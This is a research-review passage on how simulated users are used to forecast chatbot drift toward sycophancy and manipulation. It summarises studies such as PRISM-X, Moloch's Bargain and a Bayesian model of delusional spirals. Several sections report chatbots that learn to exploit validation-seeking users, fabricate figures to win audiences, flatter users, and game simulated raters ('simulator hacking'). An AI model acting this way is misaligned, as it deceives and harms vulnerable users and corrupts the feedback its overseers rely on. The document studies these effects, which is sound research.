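*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used three of the four settings with a different training method. The chatbot wrote five answers to each message, and training favoured the better-rated ones. Each answer was therefore compared only with other answers to the same user, so a strange but popular answer could not be selected by reaching a top ten drawn from all users. The study trained eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 600 messages each. Half the users were gameable, so the experiments don't show whether 2% would be enough with this method.

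The study measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users became than the answers to other users. In therapy conversations, this gap shrank with model size, with a rank correlation of −0.84. It grew with model size in advice on risky acts (+0.81) and in politics (+0.72). A forecast based on the therapy results would therefore have got the direction of the size effect wrong in the other two settings.

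To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Adding notes about vulnerability changed little as long as gameable users still wrote in a more validation-seeking style. Once the researchers removed that difference, larger models became safer, much as in therapy talk. Larger models seem to be more careful when they are told plainly in the prompt that someone is vulnerable, and better at exploiting a needy tone when they are not told.

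Personas that announce their weaknesses could therefore hide drift as well as exaggerate it, because they may make a capable model more cautious. The models here (Qwen1.5, Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 1.1 and Yi) are small and old, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger in a current system.

Safety training kept models from becoming as harmful, at least in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size stayed mostly harmless. The models' answers before training on simulated feedback poorly predicted how they would change, and most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict it either. The exception, a sycophancy test, predicted the change well in the advice setting but poorly in therapy talk.

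The chatbots could also get higher ratings in harmless ways. In both advice settings, the simulated raters gave higher scores to answers that asked the user a question, and lower scores to answers that urged caution or recommended a professional. Real people in distress may or may not share these preferences. The study checked its measure of harm against three human readers, who agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. It checked the simulated ratings only against those of a second language model, and the two sets agreed poorly. If language models disagree about how pleased the same user would be, the amount of drift will depend on which model the researcher chooses.

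Drift can also come from an unintended flaw in the simulator that real people don't share. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to carry out tasks, used two versions of a simulated user, both played by the same language model. One was almost deterministic and the other varied more randomly. The agent's training results looked better with the predictable user. The paper attributes this to *simulator hacking*, in which the agent finds phrasings that reliably draw a favourable reply from that model. More varied replies reduced the problem. In a study of manipulation, simulator hacking would look like a chatbot exploiting a human weakness, so such studies should check that their results hold when a different model plays the users.

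### Winning over an audience

Unlike Williams and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) did not instruct their simulated users to like the wrong things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. In a second method, "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

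GPT-4o-mini simulated audience members using short biographies, many of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The prompts asked only which product each audience member would buy, which candidate they would support or which post they would like. The chatbots being trained had instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, but the harms are relative increases, often from a low base. In sales and elections, the abstract also combines a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The figures below each come from a single run with text feedback.

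| Task and model | Gain in contests | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

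"Unsupported figures" are any numbers that the source did not contain, which El and Zou call disinformation. For example, one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Misleading sales pitches increased by about three per thousand, and on social media the two models' results moved in opposite directions.

El and Zou repeated all their experiments with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but unsupported figures in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training Qwen only on winning social media posts raised unsupported figures by 139% with the first audience but lowered them by 12% with the second.

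Some of the reported changes may be due to chance. The untrained Qwen model's rate of unsupported figures on social media was 1.7% in the first set of experiments and 2.7% in the second, even though it had no information about its audience in either. If the same model can differ that much between batches of posts, several of the reported changes are too small to interpret. The increase in populist language is more reliable, because the rate was already high before training and rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience.

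El and Zou also tested their result on people, which is unusual in this literature. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had predicted 55.9%. This is good evidence that training on simulated shoppers made the pitches more attractive to real ones, although the statistical test treats all the choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them.

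This result is not evidence that people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would be misleading, too few to affect the result. People might have liked the livelier style and disliked the false claims. The simulated audience saw only the two messages and had nothing to check them against, but El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. El and Zou also trained each model for only one round, so the study cannot show whether the harms would grow with more rounds.

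### A user made of equations

In all these studies, the simulated user's preferences come partly from a prompt and partly from a language model, where nobody can inspect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a short probabilistic model. It examines how someone could become convinced of an outlandish belief over a long conversation with a chatbot, as some real users have.

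The simulated user starts out 50% sure that a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round, she voices an opinion, and the probability that she voices the false one equals her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, so each report multiplies her odds in favour of the side it supports by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false belief than against it, she is over 99% sure of it. In the paper, this counts as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

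Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and a user is 60% confident in a false belief. She has a 60% chance of voicing that belief, which raises her confidence to 69%, and a 40% chance of voicing the truth, which lowers it to 50%. Her confidence afterwards averages 61.5%, so a slight leaning tends to grow. In 10,000 simulated conversations, half the users became convinced of the false belief, because the facts no longer had any effect. When only one answer in ten was sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

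A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief even when it is banned from making false statements. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, which is 64% of the time. That is enough to push her further towards the false belief on average.

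Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of the sycophantic strategy and let her estimate how often the chatbot used it. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of answers were sycophantic. Above 50%, they declined because the flattery became too obvious. Sycophantic chatbots that told the truth misled these informed users more often than those that lied, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

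The paper describes its ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is too strong in one respect, because she has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult and cannot leave before the 100 rounds are over. A person who updates less logically but talks to a sister between rounds may be safer. But because the model's assumptions are all visible, anyone can add a second source of evidence or a chance of leaving and run it again, which is much harder to do cleanly with a persona prompt.

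The model also never retrains the chatbot on the user's reactions, so the chatbot changes her beliefs while its own rate of sycophancy stays fixed. To predict drift, the model would need a rule for how she rates each answer, and that rule would have to come from data on people.

Records of real spirals suggest that the equations, which account for evidence about a claim, also leave out praise of the person who makes it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, telling one person that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The logs come only from people caught up in such spirals, so we can't tell from them how often the same praise has no effect.

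## One experiment run with people and with simulated copies of them

El and Zou compared their simulated shoppers with 38 people who were unrelated to the personas. *PRISM-X* allows a much closer comparison. In that study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people talk to four chatbots and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each of those people. Two of the chatbots had been trained on ratings that these participants and others gave two years earlier, so the results also show how one round of training on real preferences changes a model.

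### The people and the four chatbots

The earlier ratings come from PRISM, a public dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants described themselves and their values, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. Most then chatted with language models, producing 8,011 conversations across 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation.

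The results depended heavily on who was rating. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. In the US sample, no model was people's favourite more than 45% of the time it appeared.

In September 2025, 530 of these people, born in 52 countries, came back for PRISM-X. The share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their old instructions still represented what they wanted. They compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

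- The *generic* chatbot had no information about the user and no extra training.
- The *prompted* chatbot had a description of the user in its prompt.
- The *pooled* chatbot had further training on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The *personal* chatbot had the same kind of training plus ten "soft tokens" per user, which are learned strings of numbers that represent a person's tastes.

The pooled and personal chatbots both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training raised the probability of answers that people had preferred and lowered the probability of rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

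Each participant did one trial on each of four topics: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which was not a topic in the PRISM data. In each trial, the participant wrote an opening message, saw an answer from each of four chatbots and picked a favourite. They then continued the conversation with the chatbots, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for each.

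### What real preferences did to the models

People picked the personal chatbot's first answer in 31.8% of trials, the pooled one's in 28.5%, the generic one's in 22.0% and the prompted one's in 17.7%. After the full conversations, they rated the personal chatbot 5.8 points higher than the generic one and the pooled chatbot 4.3 points higher. The two trained chatbots differed by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like.

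GPT-5.4 then graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The trained chatbots scored 0.50 points higher than the untrained ones on sycophancy, 0.46 higher on specificity, and 0.63 higher on *relationship-seeking*, which means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. They also wrote about 300 more characters per conversation.

People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of all of these traits. With the other measured traits held constant, a conversation's rating rose by 2.25 points for each point of sycophancy and by 1.11 for each point of relationship-seeking. Multiplying the change in each trait by its rating increase per point gives a rough idea of why people preferred the trained chatbots.

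| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +3.0 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 5.9 points, most of the roughly 6.9-point gap between the trained and untrained chatbots. Sycophancy accounts for perhaps a sixth of the gap. These are associations, and people may have talked longer because they were enjoying the conversation. But they fit the covariance formula, because sycophancy was associated with better ratings even though it wasn't the main thing people liked.

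PRISM-X therefore covers one full but slow round of a feedback loop with real people. The training data contained other models' answers rather than the chatbot's own, and nobody trained the chatbot a second time. Since people again rewarded the traits that training had increased, a second round would probably have increased them further. A language model measured all of these traits, which is a weakness. Its repeated runs agreed closely, so it is consistent, but people may not agree with it about which answers are sycophantic.

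### The right averages and the wrong individuals

To simulate each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o that person's demographic details, self-description and self-written instructions. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with all four chatbots for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked them. The researchers excluded trials in which a server error had interrupted a human conversation, leaving 1,855 trials from 497 people.

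On average, the simulated users' rankings closely matched the human ones. The researchers estimated how strongly each population favoured each chatbot, and the simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. GPT-4o ranked all four chatbots in the right order when it held its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it read the human ones. Each correlation rests on only four points, one per chatbot, but the estimates were also close in size.

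The match with individuals was much worse.

| | Random guessing | GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own | The person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite | 25% | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. A value of 0.11 means the simulated user and the person agreed about 56% of the time on which of two chatbots was better.

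A simulation can reproduce average preferences without using any information about individuals. The human results imply that the personal chatbot came first in about 33% of trials, the pooled one in 31%, the generic one in 20% and the prompted one in 16%. A simulator that picked favourites at random in those proportions would reproduce the overall ranking but match individual favourites only 27% of the time. One that always picked the personal chatbot would match about 33%, slightly more than GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations.

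GPT-4o doesn't account for all of this failure. The 68.8% figure compares a person's ranking with their own ratings from the same trial, and that person might agree less with those ratings a month later. Personal profiles also seem to predict choices poorly, whoever uses them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM data and found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. People who said they valued a quality didn't reward answers that scored higher on text measures of it. GPT-4o was prompted to rank the chatbots mainly by the person's written instructions, so its rankings may have reflected what people said they wanted rather than what they rewarded.

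Examples of a person's past judgements help a little more. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), adding them raised the average match with that person's judgements from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness.

GPT-4o also strongly favored whichever chatbot came first, despite instructions to avoid this. The order was random, so it should have chosen each position about 25% of the time.

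| Ranked best | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o holding its own | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Randomizing the order of the answers removes this bias from the averages but not from individual trials. In a simulated feedback loop, the bias would then act mostly as noise, which would weaken the link between an answer's traits and its reward and so slow drift. If the old model's answer always came first, the bias would look like a preference for the old model and could hide drift completely.

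### Which traits the simulated users rewarded

For forecasting drift, matching the traits that people reward as a group matters more than matching each person's favourite. When GPT-4o was given the human conversations, its preferences for sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity did not differ significantly from people's.

The simulated users differed more from people when they held their own conversations. Each extra point of relationship-seeking raised a chatbot's odds of ranking first by about 12% among people but had no positive effect among these simulated users. Both groups favored sycophancy, which the paper describes as a shared taste, but the effect appeared stronger among the simulated users. After adjusting for length, the paper's detailed results show that each point of sycophancy raised the odds by about 18% among people and 32% among these simulated users, a difference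 that only just reaches statistical significance.

A chatbot trained on these simulated rankings would probably have become more sycophantic, as it would with real people's rankings, and perhaps faster. It would probably not have become more relationship-seeking, so the forecast would have missed one of the two changes that real preferences produced. GPT-4o shared people's preference for relationship-seeking when it judged the human conversations, so the error seems to come from the simulated conversations rather than from its judgement alone.

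### Different conversations with the same chatbots

The simulated users chose different topics from people, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people raised some sensitive subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK, and events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

Simulated users also resembled one another much more than people did. The researchers converted each user's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then measured the distance between every pair of users within a topic. Human and simulated distances barely overlapped. For every topic, there was a cutoff distance where the share of simulated pairs closer than the cutoff was more than 90 percentage points higher than the share of human pairs. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where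 people varied most and where a study of harm would most need that variety. The researchers ran GPT-4o at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so a more random setting might have produced more varied users.

The same grader scored how the users wrote.

| Trait of the user's messages, from 1 to 10 | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
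| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

People rarely flattered the chatbots, and 90% of human conversations had the lowest possible sycophancy score. Simulated users routinely praised the chatbots and wrote in polished sentences, even though they were prompted to use a casual tone and at most 50 words per message. The prompt probably encouraged some of the repetition, because it instructed GPT-4o to reflect its personal traits and included an example in which a user with the description "I love rock and indie" says "I'm more into rock and indie".

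In response, the chatbots' answers to simulated users scored 0.41 higher on sycophancy, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on *opinionatedness*, which means taking clear positions. The difference in sycophancy is almost as large as the 0.50 increase that training caused. A developer who measured a chatbot with real users before training and with simulated users afterwards could therefore mistake the effect of switching users for drift.

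### Following sycophancy from turn to turn

The researchers also asked whether users and chatbots make each other more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. They took conversations with at least three user messages, from the two trained chatbots only, and had the grader score each message in light of what came before it.

In each round, the user writes first and the chatbot replies. The researchers fitted two equations, here without the adjustments for the participant and the chatbot:

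user's score now = a + b × chatbot's previous score + c × user's previous score

chatbot's score now = d + e × user's score now + f × chatbot's previous score

The number b measures how much a more sycophantic reply raises the user's sycophancy in the next message, and e measures how much a more sycophantic message raises the chatbot's sycophancy in its reply. The terms with c and f account for each side's tendency to stay about as sycophantic as it was before. If b and e are both positive, sycophancy on each side increases sycophancy on the other.

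| Trait and direction | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, chatbot to user (b) | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to chatbot (e) | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, chatbot to user (b) | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, user to chatbot (e) | +0.139 | −0.084 |

When people talked with chatbots, sycophancy on either side increased it on the other. Simulated users also became more sycophantic when the chatbot did, but the chatbot became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. The first row shows that simulated users can have effect fidelity without level fidelity. They were far too sycophantic overall, but their sycophancy changed by the right amount in response to the chatbot's. For relationship-seeking, they matched neither the level nor the effect, and stayed very friendly whatever the chatbot did.

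The reinforcement among people was weak. Suppose a chatbot's reply scores one point higher than usual on sycophancy. The user's next message then scores 0.057 higher, which adds 0.057 × 0.151, or about 0.009, to the chatbot's next reply. Direct carryover from the chatbot's previous reply adds 0.39. After two rounds, about 0.16 of the original point remains, and 0.15 would have remained if the user had not reacted. With simulated users, about 0.06 remains, mainly because the direct carryover is smaller (0.25 instead of 0.39). Typical conversations don't appear to escalate, although a few could do so without it showing in the average.

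The reversed sign could matter more over repeated training. In the human conversations, the chatbots gave somewhat more flattering answers to more flattering users, and retraining could widen that difference. A simulation that starts with the chatbots flattering those users less might be wrong about which users the retrained chatbots would flatter most.

### Why the sign might have changed

Both halves of the experiment used the same chatbots, so either the simulated messages differed from the real ones in a way that changed the chatbots' replies, or the analysis produced the reversal. PRISM-X does not establish which, but the published details suggest several explanations.

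The simulated users' messages may have given the chatbots less to agree with. The grader's sycophancy score depends partly on how readily the chatbot agrees with the user's views. Someone who writes "yes, and my sister is always like this" offers an opinion that the chatbot can endorse. A simulated user who praises the chatbot's last point mostly repeats the chatbot's own opinion, so a message made up largely of such praise leaves less to endorse.

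Simulated users also asked for the chatbot's opinions more often, which the grader counts as relationship-seeking. If praise tended to come with a question such as "what do you think?", the chatbot may have replied with an opinion instead of more praise. The large rise in opinionatedness fits this explanation.

The two slopes may also describe different parts of the same curve. Human scores for sycophancy were nearly all 1, so the human slope depends on the few people who were slightly flattering, while the simulated slope comes from much more flattering users. A little warmth may make a chatbot warmer while constant praise makes it more businesslike. If so, real people who praised it constantly would get the same response as the simulated users.

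Finally, the equations don't include the turn number. Simulated users became more sycophantic as their conversations went on. If the chatbots became less sycophantic over the same turns for some other reason, such as running out of things to agree with, the analysis would show a negative slope even if the chatbots never reacted to the users' sycophancy.

Editing the messages would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could delete the praise from a simulated message and send both versions to the same chatbot. They could also add praise to real users' messages. If praise made the replies less sycophantic for both simulated and real messages, the sign would depend on the amount or kind of praise rather than on who wrote the message.

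A simpler fix was to start GPT-4o from the person's actual opening message, which should have removed much of the difference in topic. GPT-4o still matched the person's favourite chatbot only about 32% of the time, and it also put the bottom two chatbots in the wrong order.

### One simulator and one session

All the simulated results come from GPT-4o with a simple persona prompt, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues call a relatively naive method. Other simulators may react differently. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), real users objected more often when the assistant challenged their position than when it agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator showed no such increase, but another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to real users. The same paper cites PRISM-X as evidence that people and their simulated copies have similar slopes, but that is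 true of only one of the four paths in the table above.

The choice of simulator doesn't always matter. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, three assistants' failure rates barely changed when a different model played the user. One assistant failed 38% to 42% of the time, depending on which of the three simulators was used. But the test compared the simulators only with one another, so all three could still differ from people. *MIMESIS* (2026) and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) test fine-tuned simulators against real users' messages from PRISM.

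PRISM-X measured paid crowdworkers' preferences within a single session and did not check later whether the chatbots' advice had helped. The chatbots had instructions to keep each answer to around 50 words. The results also depend on the type of feedback. Participants' stated preferences and their behaviour, such as which chatbot they spoke to first or how much they wrote, pointed to the same top chatbot only about 30–39% of the time. A simulator that matched people's stated preferences exactly could still be a poor guide for a company that trains on behaviour.

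The study also did not train a chatbot on the simulated rankings. Doing so would take only one more round, with one copy of the pooled chatbot trained on the participants' rankings, another trained on GPT-4o's, and the same people comparing the two.

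## Whether a simulated population is as varied and as stable as a real one

GPT-4o's copies of the PRISM-X participants resembled one another far more than the participants did. Other studies of personas have found the same lack of variety, which most affects the number of unusual people in a simulation. If users' taste for validation follows a bell curve, and only those more than two standard deviations above the average would reward an answer that harms them, about 23 in every 1,000 users would do so. A simulation with the right average but 30% less spread would have only about 2 such users per 1,000, and one with 13% less spread would have about 11.

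### Flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared people's written answers with those of four language models playing members of the same groups. The 3,200 participants came from 16 groups, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision, and wrote about topics such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model were less varied than 100 from people. When the answers were sorted into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually fell into only three. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4's answers turned into gibberish before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

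The models also tended to write like outsiders. Wang and colleagues had some participants write as members of groups they did not belong to, and for several groups the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what actual members wrote. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not see the crowds at the border. A simulated lonely or dependent user may likewise reflect what other people write about such users.

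Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training on text, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model gets the best score in the usual training when its probabilities match how often people write each thing, including rare things. Later training as a polite assistant probably contributes, although a model trained without moralising examples also gave answers that varied little. All four models date from 2023.

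Personas also reduce the variety in preferences, which are what a feedback loop learns from. For *PersonalLLM* (2025), Zollo, Siah and colleagues used a reward model to score eight good answers to each prompt from the viewpoint of each of 1,000 personas from the PersonaHub collection. On close to 90% of prompts, a majority of personas had the same favourite. The team also built 1,000 users without personas by giving each one a different random weighting of ten reward models. These users had a majority favourite on only about half the prompts. At least five of the eight answers were some user's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts in this group, compared with 30% for the personas.

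No people judged these answers, so the comparison doesn't show which population is closer to a real one. But the weighting method has a setting that controls how much the simulated users disagree. A researcher could vary it to test whether a forecast of drift depends on how varied those users are.

### Copies of particular people

More information about each person might restore the variety. A *digital twin* is a language model that uses a lot of information about one real person to answer as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 1,784 participants and 164 measured outcomes.

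| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, so the accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation of 0.20 is more informative. It means that the twins of people who give high answers are only slightly more likely to give high answers themselves.

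The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the person they were copying (0.252 away). The twins' answers also expressed more trust in other people and their fairness than real people's answers did, and they matched individuals less well on questions with a socially desirable answer. Both errors could matter in a study of manipulation, because simulated users who are more trusting may be easier to mislead, and those who give socially desirable answers may not admit to wanting approval for a bad habit.

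The best results so far come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version, then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person.

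People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues had the participants repeat the survey two weeks later. The participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. The model matched 69.4%, which is 87% of the participants' rate. The first version of the study reported 85% on this relative measure, as Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) explains. That figure is easy to misread as the share of answers the model got right. A model given only demographic facts matched 60.4%, or 76% of the participants' rate.

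Adding survey answers to the interviews helped further, and it also made the simulated population more like the real one.

| | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical effect in five experiments, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

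The 30% and 13% in the bell-curve example come from the second row. If the spread in users' taste for validation shrank as much as the spread in these survey answers did, even a simulation based on two hours of interview and a long survey would leave out about half of the most extreme users.

The error in the last row is a bigger problem for forecasting drift, because effects in the simulated experiments were typically about five times too large. Park and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of answers, so too little spread inflates it, but a spread 0.87 times the real one would inflate it by only about 15%. In a feedback loop, this overreaction acts like much stronger training.

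The copies were also no better at predicting choices in economic games played for real money. None of the prompted versions predicted these choices better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Tapping thumbs-up on a flattering answer is arguably more like making one of these choices than stating an opinion in a survey.

Peng and colleagues had objected that Park's data were not public and that the interviews might contain answers to the survey. Park and colleagues had removed duplicated questions, and they now estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. They also repeated one of Peng's tests. Copies based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model given no information about the person 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had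 found that copies agreed more often with the uninformed model than with the real person.

The questions may explain the disagreement. The General Social Survey covers work, religion and politics, which people had talked about for two hours, whereas Peng's studies asked about new situations, such as whether to share a particular article. A copy may be faithful on subjects the person has discussed and generic on everything else, including how they would react to a chatbot that doesn't exist yet. The model's age probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people, notes that Park's tests compare recorded answers and do not cover live interaction or change over time.

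### Whom the simulation gets wrong

A simulated population can also fit some groups better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this with a customer-service test in which an AI agent, GPT-4o, changes orders and handles returns for an online shop. They ran the test five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, then did the same tasks with the same agent.

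| Participants | Agent's success with them | Simulation too optimistic by | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 10.6 points | 20.3 |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 16.6 points | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 |
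| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 |

The calibration error is the average absolute difference, across difficulty levels, between the success rate with people and the success rate with simulated customers. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation was off by about 12 points at a typical level, but its errors cancelled out, so its overall success rate was almost exactly right. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the errors did not cancel out, and the simulation overestimated success overall. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, but the first group was White and the second was Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, and the oldest age group had only 22 people.

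Part of the calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a 20% success rate will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks labelled 0% probably had a true success rate above zero. Americans succeeded on 31% of attempts at the tasks labelled 0%. But this labelling error is the same for every group, so it can't explain why the simulation fits one dialect so much better than another.

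Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone in 62% of those with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood the agent or did only part of what the task required. An agent trained with simulated customers would get less practice at handling such mistakes.

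The choice of simulator mattered almost as much as dialect. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The simulated customers had no demographic persona, so the study doesn't show whether describing a person's background would have helped.

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Fuller information about each person can reduce these gaps. In Park's study, adding interviews and surveys cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7 and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. People's own consistency over two weeks differed between these groups by about as much.

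### The rarest users

The users who matter most to a study of harm are much rarer than any of these groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious trouble. The last two columns below show what a random sample of 1,000 users would contain at those rates.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected in 1,000 | Chance of none |
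|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% |

A simulation would need about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one person with possible psychosis or mania, and about 67,000 to include 100 people with heightened attachment.

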